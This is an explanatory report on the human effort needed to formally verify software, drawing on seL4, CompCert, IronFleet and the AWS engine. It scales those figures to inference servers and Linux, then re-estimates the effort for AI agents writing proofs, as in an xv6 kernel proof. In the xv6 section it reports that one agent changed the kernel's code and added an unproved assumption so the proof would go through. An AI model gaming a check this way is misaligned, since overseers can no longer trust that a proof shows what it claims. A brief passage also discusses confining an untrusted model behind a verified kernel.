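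The version in that paper translates C to machine instructions in 14 passes through 8 intermediate languages. The whole chain preserves behaviour if each pass does, so each proof has to relate only two neighbouring languages. For a few optimizations, Leroy's team left the transformation unverified and instead verified a smaller checker, which compares the result with the original program and rejects the result if it cannot confirm that the two match. The parser, assembler and linker were not verified.

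CompCert is written in the language of the proof assistant Rocq, so program and proof are part of the same development. The 42,000-line version that Donaldson describes includes the compiler, its proof, and 4,000 lines that define the meaning of the languages. *Verifying a compiler* (Leroy, 2011) gives 50,000 lines and 4 person-years. *Formal Verification of Compilers*, a set of lecture slides from Portland State University, gives about 100,000 lines and 6 person-years as of 2018. If these counts are comparable, the second 50,000 lines took half as much effort as the first, presumably because the team could reuse its definitions and methods.

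### A multicore kernel, a distributed system and a cloud service

The seL4 team avoided concurrency, while researchers at Yale University developed the CertiKOS framework to deal with it directly. They used the framework to build mC2, a kernel of 6,500 lines of C and assembly that runs on several processors at once and uses many separate locks. They divided the kernel into layers and verified each layer against the interface below it. In each proof, they treated the other processors as an environment that obeys stated conditions, so they could reason about one processor at a time, almost as if the program were sequential. They then proved that every part meets the conditions the others rely on.

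One of the bugs found during the proof work was in a ticket lock, where threads take increasing numbers and wait for their turn. The original code, which had passed all the developers' tests, made a thread wait as long as the number being served was less than its own. The counter has 32 bits, so after about four billion tickets it wraps around to zero. A thread with ticket 0 would then enter immediately, even if another thread still held the lock.

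mC2's developers report spending about two person-years on concurrency, one on the framework and one on the kernel's new features. But mC2 extends an earlier sequential kernel that had taken another two person-years, so about four person-years is a fairer total.

IronFleet, a Microsoft Research project, verified programs that run on several machines. The team built one system that copies a service across machines so that it survives failures, and another that spreads a database across machines for speed. They proved functional correctness and a liveness property, which guarantees that a client that keeps sending its request eventually gets a reply, given certain assumptions about the network. Developing the method and both systems took about 3.7 person-years. Both systems worked the first time the team ran them, except for some unverified parts such as the client software. The replication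 system reached slightly less than half the peak throughput of an unverified competitor, partly because the team had to prove each optimization correct.

The AWS authorization engine has the best evidence from use. Chakarov and colleagues first considered verifying the old Java engine, but the available tools handled its exceptions and mutable data poorly, so they wrote a new engine in Dafny. They had no complete specification and reconstructed one from the old code and its documentation. About three person-months of testing against the old engine exposed 13 errors in an early version of that specification. The team then wrote its own compiler to produce Java that colleagues who didn't know Dafny could review. Throughout 2023 the new engine ran alongside the old one on live requests, and its final version gave the same answers as the old one on 10^15 of them. AWS switched over in early 2024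 without incident. The new engine handles a billion requests per second and is about three times as fast as the old one.

Of the finished projects, verified cryptography is probably the most widely used. The HACL* and EverCrypt libraries come from Project Everest, which Microsoft Research and Inria led to verify the software behind secure web connections. Chakarov and colleagues note that Firefox and the Linux kernel both include EverCrypt code. Cryptography has two advantages that the AWS engine lacked. Published standards define exactly what the algorithms must compute, and the code depends on few outside libraries, so there is little environment to model.

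| Project | Verified program | Specification and proof | Ratio | Person-years | Property | Published, and use since |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8,700 lines of C, of which the proof covers about 7,500 | 165,000 lines of refinement proof; 200,000 in all | 19 to 23 | 20, of which 11 specific to the kernel; 2.5 more for design and code | Functional correctness on one processor | 2009; aerospace, autonomous aircraft, connected devices |
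| CompCert | 6,000 lines of Rocq | 32,000 lines of proof, plus 4,000 defining the languages | 5 to 6 | 4 by 2011, 6 by 2018, for larger versions | Compiled program behaves as its source allows | 2009; a commercial product |
| CertiKOS (mC2) | 6,500 lines of C and assembly | At least 95,000 lines | About 15 or more | 2 for concurrency, 2 for the earlier kernel | Functional correctness on several processors; every system call returns | 2016; an unmanned ground vehicle in a research project |
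| IronFleet | About 5,100 lines of Dafny | About 39,000 lines | 7.7 | 3.7, including the method | Functional correctness and liveness | 2015; research systems |
| AWS authorization engine | 2,751 lines of Dafny | 11,570 lines, plus 1,557 of library assumptions | 4.2 to 4.8 | No published total; four calendar years | Same answers as a simple reference function | 2025; in production since early 2024 |

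### Why the ratios differ

IronFleet gives the clearest evidence of how the property being proved affects the amount of proof, because the team and tools stay the same. Its ratio of proof to code falls from 7.7 to 5.4 without the liveness proofs, so about 30% of the proof is there to guarantee that requests eventually get answers.

The effect of concurrency is harder to see in the ratio of proof to code. mC2 has less proof per line of code than seL4, although concurrency would be expected to require more. Part of the reason may be that the mC2 count leaves out proofs from the earlier kernel, and part is that the two teams used different proof assistants and organized their proofs differently. The effect on total effort is clear, since concurrency doubled the person-years the kernel required.

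The structure of the program probably explains much of the gap between seL4 and CompCert. A compiler divides into passes with small interfaces, while a microkernel's code is compact and highly interdependent, and every function has to preserve invariants about data that other functions use. Inference servers look more like a kernel than a compiler in this respect, because their caching, batching and scheduling all work on the same memory.

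All five teams also wrote their programs with proof in mind, and none verified an existing program as it stood. The seL4 developers banned several ordinary features of C, including calls through function pointers and taking the address of a local variable. They also disabled interrupts while the kernel runs, except at a few chosen points. The AWS team replaced an engine that already worked. The records are therefore of very little use for estimating the effort of verifying a large existing server such as vLLM in place, except that they show experienced teams avoided doing so.

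The ratio of proof to code depends on the tools, even when the program does the same job. *Verus*, the paper on the verifier of that name, compares Verus and Dafny versions of IronFleet's database, and the Verus version needs fewer lines of proof per line of code. Automatic solvers also help explain the low ratios for IronFleet and AWS, but the shorter proofs still took effort, because engineers may spend days finding the hint that makes a solver succeed. When AI agents write the proof, there is little pressure to keep it short. Ebner (2026), in *SafeJIT*, reports a proof about 75 times as long as the program, which agents produced in four weeks.

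Finally, lines of program are not equivalent across languages. One line of Rocq or Dafny can do as much as several lines of C, so ratios of 5 for CompCert and 19 for seL4 do not mean that an equally capable program needs a quarter of the proof when written in Rocq.

### Costs outside the published figures

All of these projects relied on tools that other people had already built. Isabelle, Rocq and Dafny each took many years to develop, and the table doesn't include that work. The CertiKOS developers also used a modified version of CompCert to carry their proofs from C down to assembly, so they benefited from some of the 4 to 6 person-years spent on CompCert. A team that can use existing tools is right to leave this work out of its estimate. A team that needs new ones, for example to reason about GPU programs, should expect a tooling effort closer to seL4's, where tools and libraries took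 9 of the 20 person-years.

The figures differ in how much ordinary engineering they include. seL4's 20 person-years cover only the proof, while IronFleet's 3.7 cover the programs too. At AWS, two-thirds of the effort went into compilation and testing, which the number of lines of proof does not reflect. The AWS engine is also the only one of the five that had to replace a busy production system without customers noticing. Replacing an inference server with a verified one would be much the same task, so I expect the work outside the proof to be large.

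The published totals also mostly count work by people who already knew how to use proof assistants, which Donaldson describes as having a steep learning curve. The kernel and compiler teams included some of the leading experts in the field. An organization that has to train its engineers first will need longer for the same proof.

The records also stop at or near the first complete proof, so they leave out most of the effort later spent changing the program. They come from projects that succeeded, since teams that abandon a verification rarely publish how much effort they spent. The average attempt was therefore probably less productive than those in the table.

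Even successful teams did not always keep detailed records of their effort. In their retrospective on seL4, Klein and colleagues could not assign effort to individual kernel functions because nobody had recorded which proofs each engineer was working on. Some of their data came from the engineers' estimates. Figures such as "about 20 person-years" are precise enough to distinguish 2 person-years of work from 20, but not 18 from 22.

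### HACMS: a partly verified system under attack

Few organizations can afford to verify a whole system, so it matters whether verifying only a small part is useful. The best test of this was High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Its vehicles included a research quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly itself.

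*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* reports that in 2013 a team of professional attackers broke into the original version of the helicopter and could have crashed it or sent it wherever they liked. Boeing's engineers then rebuilt the software of its mission computer, which communicates with the ground station and runs the camera, on seL4. They first put the existing software in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that seL4 keeps separate from everything else. They then split the software into several parts with narrow channels between them and rewrote the most critical parts to run directly on seL4.

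On the quadcopter, the camera software, the Wi-Fi link and a full copy of Linux share a virtual machine, which the designers assume an attacker may control. Only one small component holds the cryptographic keys, and all commands to the flight computer must pass through it. If seL4 enforces the separation and that component works correctly, nothing in the virtual machine can forge a command.

The verified part of the system was small. seL4 had its proofs, and tools generated further proofs that the kernel's settings matched the intended division into parts and that one kind of communication code was correct. In the helicopter, the engineers wrote the communication, cryptography and mission-management software in Ivory, a language that rules out crashes and memory errors but does not guarantee that a program does what it should. The networking code was ordinary C. The camera's virtual machine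 ran a standard Linux, which the designers expected to have vulnerabilities. The whole system had no machine-checked proof of security, only an informal argument based on its separate parts.

The attackers then tried again with all the source code and documentation, access to all external communication, and full administrator rights inside the camera's virtual machine. They could not break out of the virtual machine or disturb the rest of the helicopter. In February 2017 the helicopter flew with a safety pilot on board while malicious camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked the mission computer. The attack compromised some subsystems, but the pilot never had to touch the controls.

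This is strong evidence that a verified kernel can contain an attack on unverified software, but weaker evidence about security in general, because another team might have broken in. The designers also excluded some threats, such as radio jamming, from their analysis of the quadcopter. According to the article, systems like this can now cost less than traditional testing, but this applies to engineers who build on a kernel that somebody else has already verified.

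An AI company could use the same design by treating the model and its inference server as untrusted and surrounding them with a verified kernel and a few small trusted components. That could stop a compromised server from reading keys or opening network connections without permission. It would do much less to prevent harm through permitted channels. On the helicopter, the worst that hijacked camera software could do was send false data, and the mission manager checked that data before using it. A language model's advice or code is much harder to check.

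### Checks before borrowing a figure

seL4's numbers often circulate without their context. Nelson, Sigurbjarnarson and Wang (2017), in *Designing Systems for Push-Button Verification*, summarize it as 10,000 lines of code, 480,000 lines of proof and 11 person-years. Each number has a basis, but the 11 person-years paid for the kernel-specific part of the original proof, which was less than half as long. Taken together, they imply that one person produced about 44,000 lines of proof a year. The original record gives 10,000 if one counts all the lines and all the effort, or 15,000 for the refinement proofs and the 11 person-years. Someone planning a proof of a million lines would budget 23 person-years using the mixed figures, and between 67 and 100 using the consistent ones.

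A few questions catch most errors of this kind:

- Do the size and the effort describe the same version? If a project has grown since its first publication, look for the original paper.
- What did the person-years pay for? Counting only kernel-specific proof, the seL4 team verified about 790 lines of C per person-year. With tools, design and coding included, the figure is about 390.
- Which lines count as proof, and which as program? Cedar's misleading ratio of 0.23 shows how much this can matter.
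- What does the theorem say, and which code does it leave out? A proof that a program never crashes is not a benchmark for functional correctness, and a proof for one processor is a poor benchmark for a server that runs on many.
- Could the team change the program? If the new project has to verify existing code exactly as it is, none of the five records is a close match.
- Did people write the proof? The records in the table date from before capable AI provers, so they are a baseline for human labour and not a forecast for a project that starts now.

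## Estimating the effort for a much larger system

The simplest estimate assumes that effort grows in proportion to the size of the system. The seL4 team spent 20 person-years on 8,700 lines, or about 2.3 person-years per thousand lines. At that rate, a million lines would take about 2,300 person-years.

The same records support quite different rates. Only 11 of seL4's 20 person-years were specific to the kernel, and a project 115 times as large would not have to repeat all the other work, such as building tools. Counting the other 9 person-years once and scaling only the 11 gives about 1,300 person-years for a million lines. mC2 and IronFleet took about 0.6 and 0.7 person-years per thousand lines, which implies only 600 to 700 person-years. Dividing all 20 of seL4's person-years by the 7,500 lines that its proof covers raises the estimate to 2,700. The choice of record therefore changes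 the estimate by a factor of four, even if effort is assumed to be proportional to size.

### Applying the rule to real projects

Linux is the best-documented large project. In *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines*, the blogger sk ran four counting tools on a test version from June 2026. The 43 million includes comments, blank lines and files that are not source code. Two of the tools counted about 32.4 million lines of code. Slashdot's *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History* (2026) quotes a November count of 31.4 million for a later version. That count is lower probably because it was made with a tool that skips one type of hardware description file. At seL4's rate, 32.4 million lines would take about 75,000 person-years.

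For comparison, COCOMO, a cost model from 1981, estimates the labour needed to write a program from its size. Its basic form calculates the effort in person-months as a × (thousands of lines)^b. The "organic" setting, for small experienced teams with flexible requirements, uses a = 2.4 and b = 1.05. The "embedded" setting, for software tightly constrained by hardware and other systems, uses a = 3.6 and b = 1.20. One of sk's tools applied the organic setting to Linux and estimated 595 people for 220 months, or about 10,900 person-years. The embedded setting, which gives the 4 person-years quoted earlier for an ordinary kernel of seL4's size, gives 78,000 person-years for Linux.

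The table applies both methods to several projects. PyTorch is a library for building and training neural networks, and Chromium is the browser that Google Chrome is based on. Their sizes are round figures meant to show the order of magnitude, and the size for vLLM is a lower bound.

| Project | Lines of code | Person-years to write it (COCOMO, organic to embedded) | Person-years to verify it at seL4's rate |
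|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8,700 | 2 to 4 | 20 |
| vLLM | 100,000 | 25 to 75 | 230 |
| PyTorch | 2 million | 590 to 2,700 | 4,600 |
| Chromium | 30 million | 10,000 to 71,000 | 69,000 |
| Linux | 32.4 million | 10,900 to 78,000 | 75,000 |

The linear rule probably underestimates the labour needed to verify very large systems. In the table, verifying seL4 took five times as much labour as COCOMO's embedded setting predicts for writing it, but the linear rule's estimate for verifying Linux is about equal to the embedded setting's estimate for writing it. Verification is unlikely to take less labour relative to programming as systems grow, because a larger program has more parts that can interfere with each other. COCOMO's exponent accounts for this interference, but the linear rule does not.

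If verification instead stays at five times the embedded estimate, a million lines would take about 6,000 person-years. The multiple is also uncertain. In the talk *Proof Engineering*, Klein (2016), who led the seL4 verification, put it at two to three times the cost of high-quality embedded development, which would imply 2,400 to 3,600 person-years.

Contributor records provide a rough check on COCOMO's estimates. The Linux Foundation's *2017 Linux Kernel Report Highlights Developers' Roles and Accelerating Pace of Change* (2017) counts about 15,600 contributors from more than 1,400 companies since 2005. Corbet (2026), in *Development statistics for 6.19*, lists 2,141 developers and 227 known employers for a single release. But contributors usually work on the kernel much less than full time. The developers of that release averaged fewer than seven changes each over ten weeks. Of the 5,424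 people who first contributed between 2019 and 2022, 36% never appeared in another release. If the 15,600 contributors averaged one person-year each, their total labour by 2017 would exceed COCOMO's organic estimate for the whole 2026 kernel but fall far below its embedded estimate.

Recent developer counts are even harder to convert into labour because AI now helps to write some of the patches. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever and delivers faster storage*, reports 3,021 developers for the October release, about 40% more than in February.

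Linux also grows faster than any plausible team could verify it by hand. Between version 7.1 and the first test version of 7.2, it gained about 563,000 lines, of which perhaps 430,000 were code. Verifying that much code at seL4's rate would take almost 1,000 person-years, and a new release comes out every nine or ten weeks. Keeping up with the growth alone would require more than 5,000 people working full-time on proofs.

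Only part of the Linux kernel would need to be verified. The driver for AMD graphics chips alone has 6.35 million lines, about 15% of the total, and many of them are generated lists of hardware registers that would need very little proof per line. Any one machine also uses only a small part of the kernel's drivers. An AI company that based its estimate on the kernel's total size would therefore overstate the effort several times over, even if the rate per line were right.

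### What the seL4 studies found

The seL4 team later used its own records to look for better predictors of effort. Three of its studies link code size to specification size, statement size to proof size, and proof size to the effort spent on the proof.

In the first study, Staples, Kolanski and colleagues (2013) compared the size of each seL4 system call's specification with the size of its code. The two sizes rise together almost in a straight line, with a correlation of 0.95 between the executable specification and the C code. Function points, a standard measure of how much a program does according to its requirements, predicted code size poorly, with a correlation of 0.19. A planner can therefore estimate the size of the code from a formal specification, or the reverse, but an informal list of features is likely to give a poor estimate.

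Staples, Jeffery and Andronick (2014) examined nine projects connected with seL4 and found that effort in person-weeks is proportional to lines of proof. According to Klein and colleagues, proof size explains 91% of the variation in effort between projects. A separate comparison of 24 individual contributions gives 93%, but the number of lines per week is significantly different. One reason is that the second comparison included every line the engineers changed, while the first included only the lines in the finished proof.

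The quadratic result comes from *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification* by Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015). They analysed 15,018 lemmas, with about 215,000 lines of proof, from seL4 and the two largest software verifications in the Archive of Formal Proofs, a public library of Isabelle proofs. For each lemma, they counted the distinct definitions that its statement depends on and the total lines needed to prove it. Within each project, the number of lines grew roughly with the square of the number of definitions, so a statement that depends on twice as many definitions needs about four times as much proof. For the largest set of seL4 invariants, a quadratic curve explains 94% of the variation in proof length.

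A plausible reason is that proving a program preserves an invariant requires checking each piece of data the invariant mentions against each piece of code that could change it. If the amounts of data and code both double, the number of combinations quadruples.

Engineers often state a lemma in more detail than its proof requires, so Matichuk and colleagues adjusted their data by removing definitions that the proof never uses. Without this adjustment, the correlation is much weaker in most projects. A planner has to make the same adjustment before the proof exists, by guessing which definitions it won't use. The curves also differ widely between projects, so a planner needs some finished proofs from the same project to know how steep its curve is.

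Klein and colleagues describe a later study of the whole archive, which found a good quadratic fit for only about 50 of some 200 entries. Software verification was the best-represented subject among those 50, which is encouraging for estimating the effort to verify larger systems. But no such rule can be general. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, takes one line to state but took mathematicians more than three centuries to prove.

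### From single statements to whole systems

If the three results could be combined, effort would grow with the square of the code, because code is proportional to specification, proof grows with the square of the statement, and effort is proportional to proof. A million lines is 115 times the size of seL4, so verifying it would take about 13,200 times the effort, or 264,000 person-years.

The studies do not support this number. The quadratic result applies to the statements of single lemmas, not to a whole system's specification. Klein and colleagues note that nobody has yet shown that the size of lemma statements scales with the size of the whole specification. They offer the combined result as an indication and regard a predictive model as an open problem.

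Data on whole systems is too sparse to settle how proof size grows. *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), a post on the microkerneldude blog by Gernot Heiser of the seL4 project, compares six verified systems and argues that the ratio of proof to code is meaningless, because proof should grow with the square of the specification. Three of the six have hand-written proofs: seL4, CertiKOS, and SeKVM, a version of Linux's virtual-machine software with a small verified core. The table gives sizes in thousands of lines. Its last two columns show the proof sizes predicted for CertiKOS and SeKVM from seL4's figures, one assuming a constant ratio of proof to code and the other assuming growth with the square of the specification.

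| System | Code | Specification | Actual proof | Predicted, proportional to code | Predicted, square of specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8.5 | 4.9 | 165 | (basis) | (basis) |
| CertiKOS | 6.5 | 1.4 | 95 | 126 | 13 |
| SeKVM | 3.8 | 1.7 | 24 | 74 | 20 |

The quadratic rule fits SeKVM well but underestimates CertiKOS by a factor of seven, while the linear rule fits CertiKOS well but overestimates SeKVM by a factor of three. The sizes are also disputed, since *PROMISE* (Ahn, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) gives CertiKOS nearly 200,000 lines of proof. Heiser's criticism of the ratio is fair, but these systems do not show that the square of the specification's size is a better guide for a whole system.

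How well the system divides into parts matters more. Suppose that proving one statement of size s takes s² units of effort. If the system splits into n independent parts of size s/n, each takes (s/n)², and the total is n × (s/n)² = s²/n. For the million-line system, ten independent parts would reduce the estimate from 264,000 person-years to about 26,000, and 115 would reduce it to 2,300. The linear rule is therefore equivalent to assuming that the system consists of 115 independent parts, each as hard to verify as seL4.

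Real parts are never fully independent. The microkerneldude post points out that the specifications of the parts usually add up to more than the specification of the whole, and that someone also has to prove that the parts work together. If each part's statement must also include a description, of size c, of its neighbours, the total effort becomes n × (s/n + c)². With s = 100 and c = 5, the total is 2,250 for ten parts, 2,000 for twenty and 2,450 for fifty, so beyond a certain point more splitting increases the effort.

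Total effort is lowest with s/c parts, where it equals 4sc. If interfaces stay the same size as the system grows, effort grows only in proportion to s, so the linear rule can hold even when the effort for each statement is quadratic. Doubling the size of the interfaces doubles the total. Keeping interfaces small may therefore save more labour than having a team of faster provers.

System software may not divide so neatly. Ahn and colleagues count more than 100,000 lemmas and theorems in the seL4 proofs, with long chains of dependencies across files. The microkerneldude post argues that seL4 can hardly be split at all, and describes a microkernel as what is left once all the easy parts are removed. seL4's rate may therefore be too high for ordinary code, such as a parser or a typical driver, which has fewer connections to other code. An inference server has both kinds of code. Its request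 parsing should separate easily from its caching, batching and scheduling, which are tightly connected.

A planner can avoid some of this guesswork by estimating from the bottom up. *Code to Qed, the Project Manager's Guide to Proof Engineering* (2024) describes how to structure a proof, plan its steps and estimate their effort without relying on similar past projects. Its evidence comes only from one small kernel and one project manager's feedback. Still, verifying a few representative parts first and recording the hours for each would be a better basis for an estimate than any published ratio.

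### How scope changes the total

Changing what has to be proved can reduce the total far more than choosing a better formula.

The most effective way to reduce the effort is to verify less code. At seL4's rate, a core of 10,000 lines would take about 23 person-years, a hundredth of the estimate for a million lines. This works only if the core can enforce the important property whatever the rest of the system does, as it could on the HACMS helicopter. A verified kernel cannot, for example, ensure that an unverified inference server computes the right answer.

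Proving a weaker property than functional correctness saves less effort than one might expect, at least for programs in C. Memory safety means that a program never reads or writes memory it should not, for example past the end of an array. Proving this for a kernel in C requires showing that every pointer is valid whenever the code uses it, which takes many of the same invariants as functional correctness. The proof of isolation between programs in seL4 also depended on functional correctness. Klein and colleagues proved isolation for the abstract specification and used the existing correctness proof to show that it also holds for the code. They report that this was much easier than proving isolation on the code directly.

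#### Generating code and proof together

Another option is to let a compiler write part of the proof. Klein and colleagues describe Cogent, a programming language for system software such as file systems. Its compiler translates each program into C and produces a mathematical description of the program, along with an Isabelle proof that the C code matches the description. Engineers then use the description, which has no pointers or changing memory, to prove the properties they care about.

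Cogent makes this possible with linear types, which require the program to use each changeable object exactly once. This prevents one part of a program from changing an object that another part also holds. Engineers working on seL4 had to prove by hand that objects in memory do not overlap, whereas Cogent's type checker guarantees it.

The team used Cogent to write BilbyFs, a file system for flash memory, and proved two of its main operations correct. This took about 0.69 person-months per 100 lines of Cogent, compared with 1.65 per 100 lines of C in seL4. At those rates, a million lines would take about 575 person-years in Cogent and 1,375 in C. The raw figures imply a saving of 58%, but Klein and colleagues claim only a third to a half. The BilbyFs proof is incomplete, and finishing it might reveal further invariants. A line of Cogent also doesn't implement the same amount of functionality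 as a line of C, and a file system may be easier to verify than a kernel.

The method makes code slower and restricts the data structures it can use. The file systems mostly ran within 10 to 20% of the speed of versions in C, but an operation that copies data in a tight loop could be ten times slower. Linear types rule out data structures in which several objects point to each other, so programmers have to write those in C and verify them separately. This is a serious limitation for an inference server with prefix caching.

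#### Rewriting in a safer language

Rust, a language for system software, takes a similar approach but doesn't require the programmer to write proofs. Its compiler rejects code that could misuse memory, unless the programmer has marked it as unsafe. *The Great Refactor* (2025), a proposal from the US think tank Institute for Progress, would use AI to translate 100 million lines of widely used open-source code into Rust before 2030. The project would cost about $100 million over five years, or $1 per line, and employ tens of people. IEEE Spectrum lists securing that money among the project's main challenges.

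IFP attributes about 70% of vulnerabilities in C and C++ code to memory errors and estimates that the project would save about $2 billion. It assumes that attackers exploit 0.5% of vulnerabilities at an average cost of $4.8 million, and that each vulnerability costs $3,000 to fix. Avoiding one vulnerability therefore saves $27,000, so saving $2 billion requires avoiding about 74,000, or one for every 1,350 lines. That density seems high for mature libraries, and the estimated saving falls in proportion if the true density is lower.

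The price of $1 per line depends on AI, so it can't be used to estimate the cost of human labour. IFP itself estimates that experts would need several person-years to translate even a moderately sized program by hand. In a conference keynote, Wallach (2026) cites an industry estimate of $1 trillion to rewrite a billion lines, or $1,000 per line. Verifying seL4 cost about $310 per line if a person-year costs $135,000, the figure implied by sk's cost estimate for Linux. It would be surprising if rewriting a program cost three times as much as verifying one, so the higher figure presumably includes working out what old code does, testing its replacement and moving users over, none of which seL4's 20 person-years cover.

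A logical error in a Rust program can still produce wrong answers or show one customer's data to another. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* (2025) describes a $5 million DARPA award to four universities for tools that would translate C into Rust and prove that the result behaves like the original. The old program serves as the specification, so no one has to write a separate one, but the new program also inherits the old one's logical errors.

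Memory-safe rewrites have reached users. Prossimo's *Four Years of Momentum* (2026) reports that a memory-safe version of sudo, the tool that gives users administrator rights, became the default in the Linux distribution Ubuntu in late 2025. Replacing the code of a large existing system piece by piece is slower. Rust, a memory-safe language, made up only about 0.35% of the code in the Linux kernel in June 2026.

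### A range for human provers

The table estimates the person-years that experienced people would need for a first complete proof of functional correctness. The low column uses mC2's rate, the middle column uses seL4's, and the high column uses five times COCOMO's embedded estimate to allow for the extra difficulty of large systems.

| Target | Lines of code | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
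| Small core, such as a kernel | 10,000 | 6 | 23 | 24 |
| Inference server | 100,000 | 60 | 230 | 380 |
| Larger software stack | 1 million | 600 | 2,300 | 6,000 |
| All of Linux | 32.4 million | 20,000 | 75,000 | 390,000 |

For a million lines of code, a range of 600 to 6,000 person-years is defensible if the designers can divide the system into parts with small, stable interfaces. If it divides into only about ten parts, quadratic scaling would put the effort closer to 26,000 person-years, although no project has tested that scaling on a system this large. The low end also assumes that the tools already exist and that the team can change the code to suit the proof.

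People could verify a small core by hand, as several teams have shown. An inference server would be about ten times larger than any finished project in the records, but a rich company or a government could pay to verify it. Verifying a million lines of code would probably require more proof experts than anyone could hire, and verifying all of Linux by hand is not feasible.

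## Re-estimating when AI agents write the proofs

The estimate of 600 to 6,000 person-years for a million lines assumes that people write every proof. In 2026, several researchers gave that job to AI agents, which are language models that work through long tasks on their own, running tools and correcting their own attempts. The most useful result for planning is a proof about the xv6 operating-system kernel, because xv6 is almost as large as seL4 and a detailed record of the work is public.

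### The xv6 proof

xv6 is a small Unix-like system that MIT uses for teaching. Its kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, runs on several processor cores at once, and provides processes, pipes and a file system that survives power failures. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, describe how they directed agents to verify it in the proof assistant Rocq.

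The theorem is about the compiled kernel, so nobody has to trust the C compiler. It covers every execution of a model computer that starts with the kernel's bytes in memory and a given disk image. The processor model is the official formal description of RISC-V, an open processor design. Kaashoek and Zeldovich added models of shared memory, the disk, the serial ports, interrupts and power failures. They proved that the kernel's data stays consistent in every execution, and that the console shows only allowed responses to what the user types. For example, after `echo hello world`, the system may print "hello world" or one of a few listed errors, such as a failure to start the program when memory runs out. The theorem also covers several other commands, pipes between them, and files that have to survive a reboot.

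The theorem leaves out some important properties. There is no liveness proof, so a machine that never printed anything would satisfy the theorem, and the system had to be run to confirm that it responds. There is also no proof that one process cannot learn another's data. The memory model assumes that each core's writes take effect in order, which RISC-V does not require of every chip. If a user overwrites the shell, the theorem still guarantees the kernel's consistency but nothing about the console.

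The work took two people 102 days, starting from only an idea. The result has about 1.6 million lines of Rocq. Tools generated 331,000 of these, mainly by translating the hardware model and the compiled programs, and agents wrote the other 1.27 million. That is about 190 written lines per line of kernel code, compared with about 20 for seL4. Roughly a fifth of the written lines concern the shell and other user programs, and another fifth is general machinery that could be reused for other systems.

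The authors typed 6,058 prompts with a median length of 13 words, most of which told an agent which function to specify and prove next. The agents ran for 2,153 hours, counting parallel sessions separately and including time spent waiting for Rocq. The true totals are somewhat higher because the agent software had deleted about 9% of the session records.

The work exposed 13 bugs: ten in the kernel, one in the search program `grep`, one in the official RISC-V model and one in the tool that translates that model for the proof assistant Lean. The proof uses separation logic, in which code may touch only the memory and devices it currently owns, and taking a lock transfers ownership. This lets a prover verify one function at a time, even on a machine with many cores. It also revealed a kernel bug in which two parts of xv6 could overflow the serial port's buffer. Each part checked that the buffer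 had room before writing, but both could pass the check at the same time. Each had a valid proof on its own, but the proofs could not be combined because both required ownership of the port.

xv6 also differs from the five older projects in that it already existed and nobody had designed it for verification. Apart from fixing bugs, the authors made few changes, such as removing a debugging command that ignored locks. This is the best evidence so far that a team can verify existing code without rewriting it first, though xv6 is unusually clean code.

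### What the authors still designed

Kaashoek and Zeldovich planned the proof framework, MachCSL, and were heavily involved in designing its layers, abstractions and specifications. Together, their prompts are about three times as long as their paper. They found agents effective at proving a function correct once it had a clear specification, but not at all good at inventing abstractions.

The file system is the clearest example. The agents at first described every operation by its effect on the raw contents of disk blocks, which made the specifications long and fragile, and they could not finish the proofs. They finished after being made to define files and directories as abstract objects and to specify just once how these correspond to disk blocks. Agents were also weak at deciding which function should own which shared data, the central design question in a proof about concurrent code.

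When a task was beyond them, agents often kept adding lemmas and case distinctions for days without getting closer to a proof. One agent changed the kernel's code and added an unproved assumption to get around a bug it had not noticed. The researchers usually discarded the work and started again with a more precise goal. Three parts of the proof took three attempts each. The researchers attribute these failures to their own incomplete understanding of the problem, and they used the failed attempts to improve it.

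Agents could sometimes replace this human effort by criticizing each other's work. One agent spent about two days revising a design for the disk cache without success. Two other agents were then brought in to review the design, and the three passed it back and forth about ten times in a few hours. The original agent then finished the proof in one pass of about two hours.

The authors also missed a serious gap for some time. Near the end, they asked an agent to confirm that all the open tasks were complete. It replied that the theorem about crashes was still empty because it assumed every reboot started with a fresh disk. An agent had already recorded this in a design document, among many details the authors had not read.

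### The revised estimate

Two people can contribute at most 204 person-days in 102 days, or 0.56 person-years if they keep normal working weeks. That is 0.084 person-years per thousand lines of the xv6 kernel, about 1/27 of seL4's rate. At the xv6 rate, a million lines would take about 84 person-years.

The two projects are not like for like, and the differences do not all point the same way.

The two proofs establish different properties. The first seL4 proof covered C code on one processor and assumed the compiler was correct, while the xv6 proof covers machine code, eight cores, the disk and power failures, so the factor of 27 understates the saving in this respect. But seL4's theorem relates the whole kernel to an abstract specification, whereas xv6's specifications have gaps. For example, they do not support reasoning about programs that use a file after someone has deleted it, which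 Unix allows while the file is open.

The xv6 project had an advantage in expertise, since Kaashoek helped create xv6 and both authors had verified file systems before. The seL4 team also included leading experts, but they had to work out for the first time how to verify a kernel of that kind.

The frameworks also differ. The 102 days include building MachCSL, but MachCSL is built on the existing RISC-V model and on Iris, a Rocq library for separation logic that other researchers had refined for more than a decade. Counting only seL4's 11 kernel-specific person-years reduces the factor from 27 to 15. That is probably too low, because the xv6 figure still includes the work of building MachCSL.

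The kernels are similar in size, so comparing them requires no extrapolation. But xv6 is a teaching system written to be simple rather than fast, which makes it easier to verify.

The choice of baseline matters as much as any of these differences. mC2, the multicore kernel from Yale, took about 0.6 person-years per thousand lines without AI, about seven times the xv6 rate. The saving in expert labour is therefore better summarised as a factor of 7 to 27 than as a factor of 27.

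Extrapolation is a bigger problem, because a million lines is 150 times the size of xv6. The figure of 84 person-years depends on the system dividing into 150 independent parts. If it divides into only ten, and effort within each part grows with the square of its size, the total is about 1,260 person-years. For an inference server of 100,000 lines, only 15 times the size of xv6, the choice between linear and quadratic growth matters much less. Linear growth gives 8.4 person-years, and quadratic growth with ten parts gives about 13. If the server does not divide at all, quadratic growth gives about 126.

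The quadratic rule may no longer describe human effort. It came from projects in which people wrote the proofs, so their effort grew with proof length. On xv6, agents wrote the proofs, and people spent their time on abstractions and ownership. Human effort may now depend mainly on how many hard design problems a system contains, and nobody has measured how that number grows with system size.

### What the agents cost

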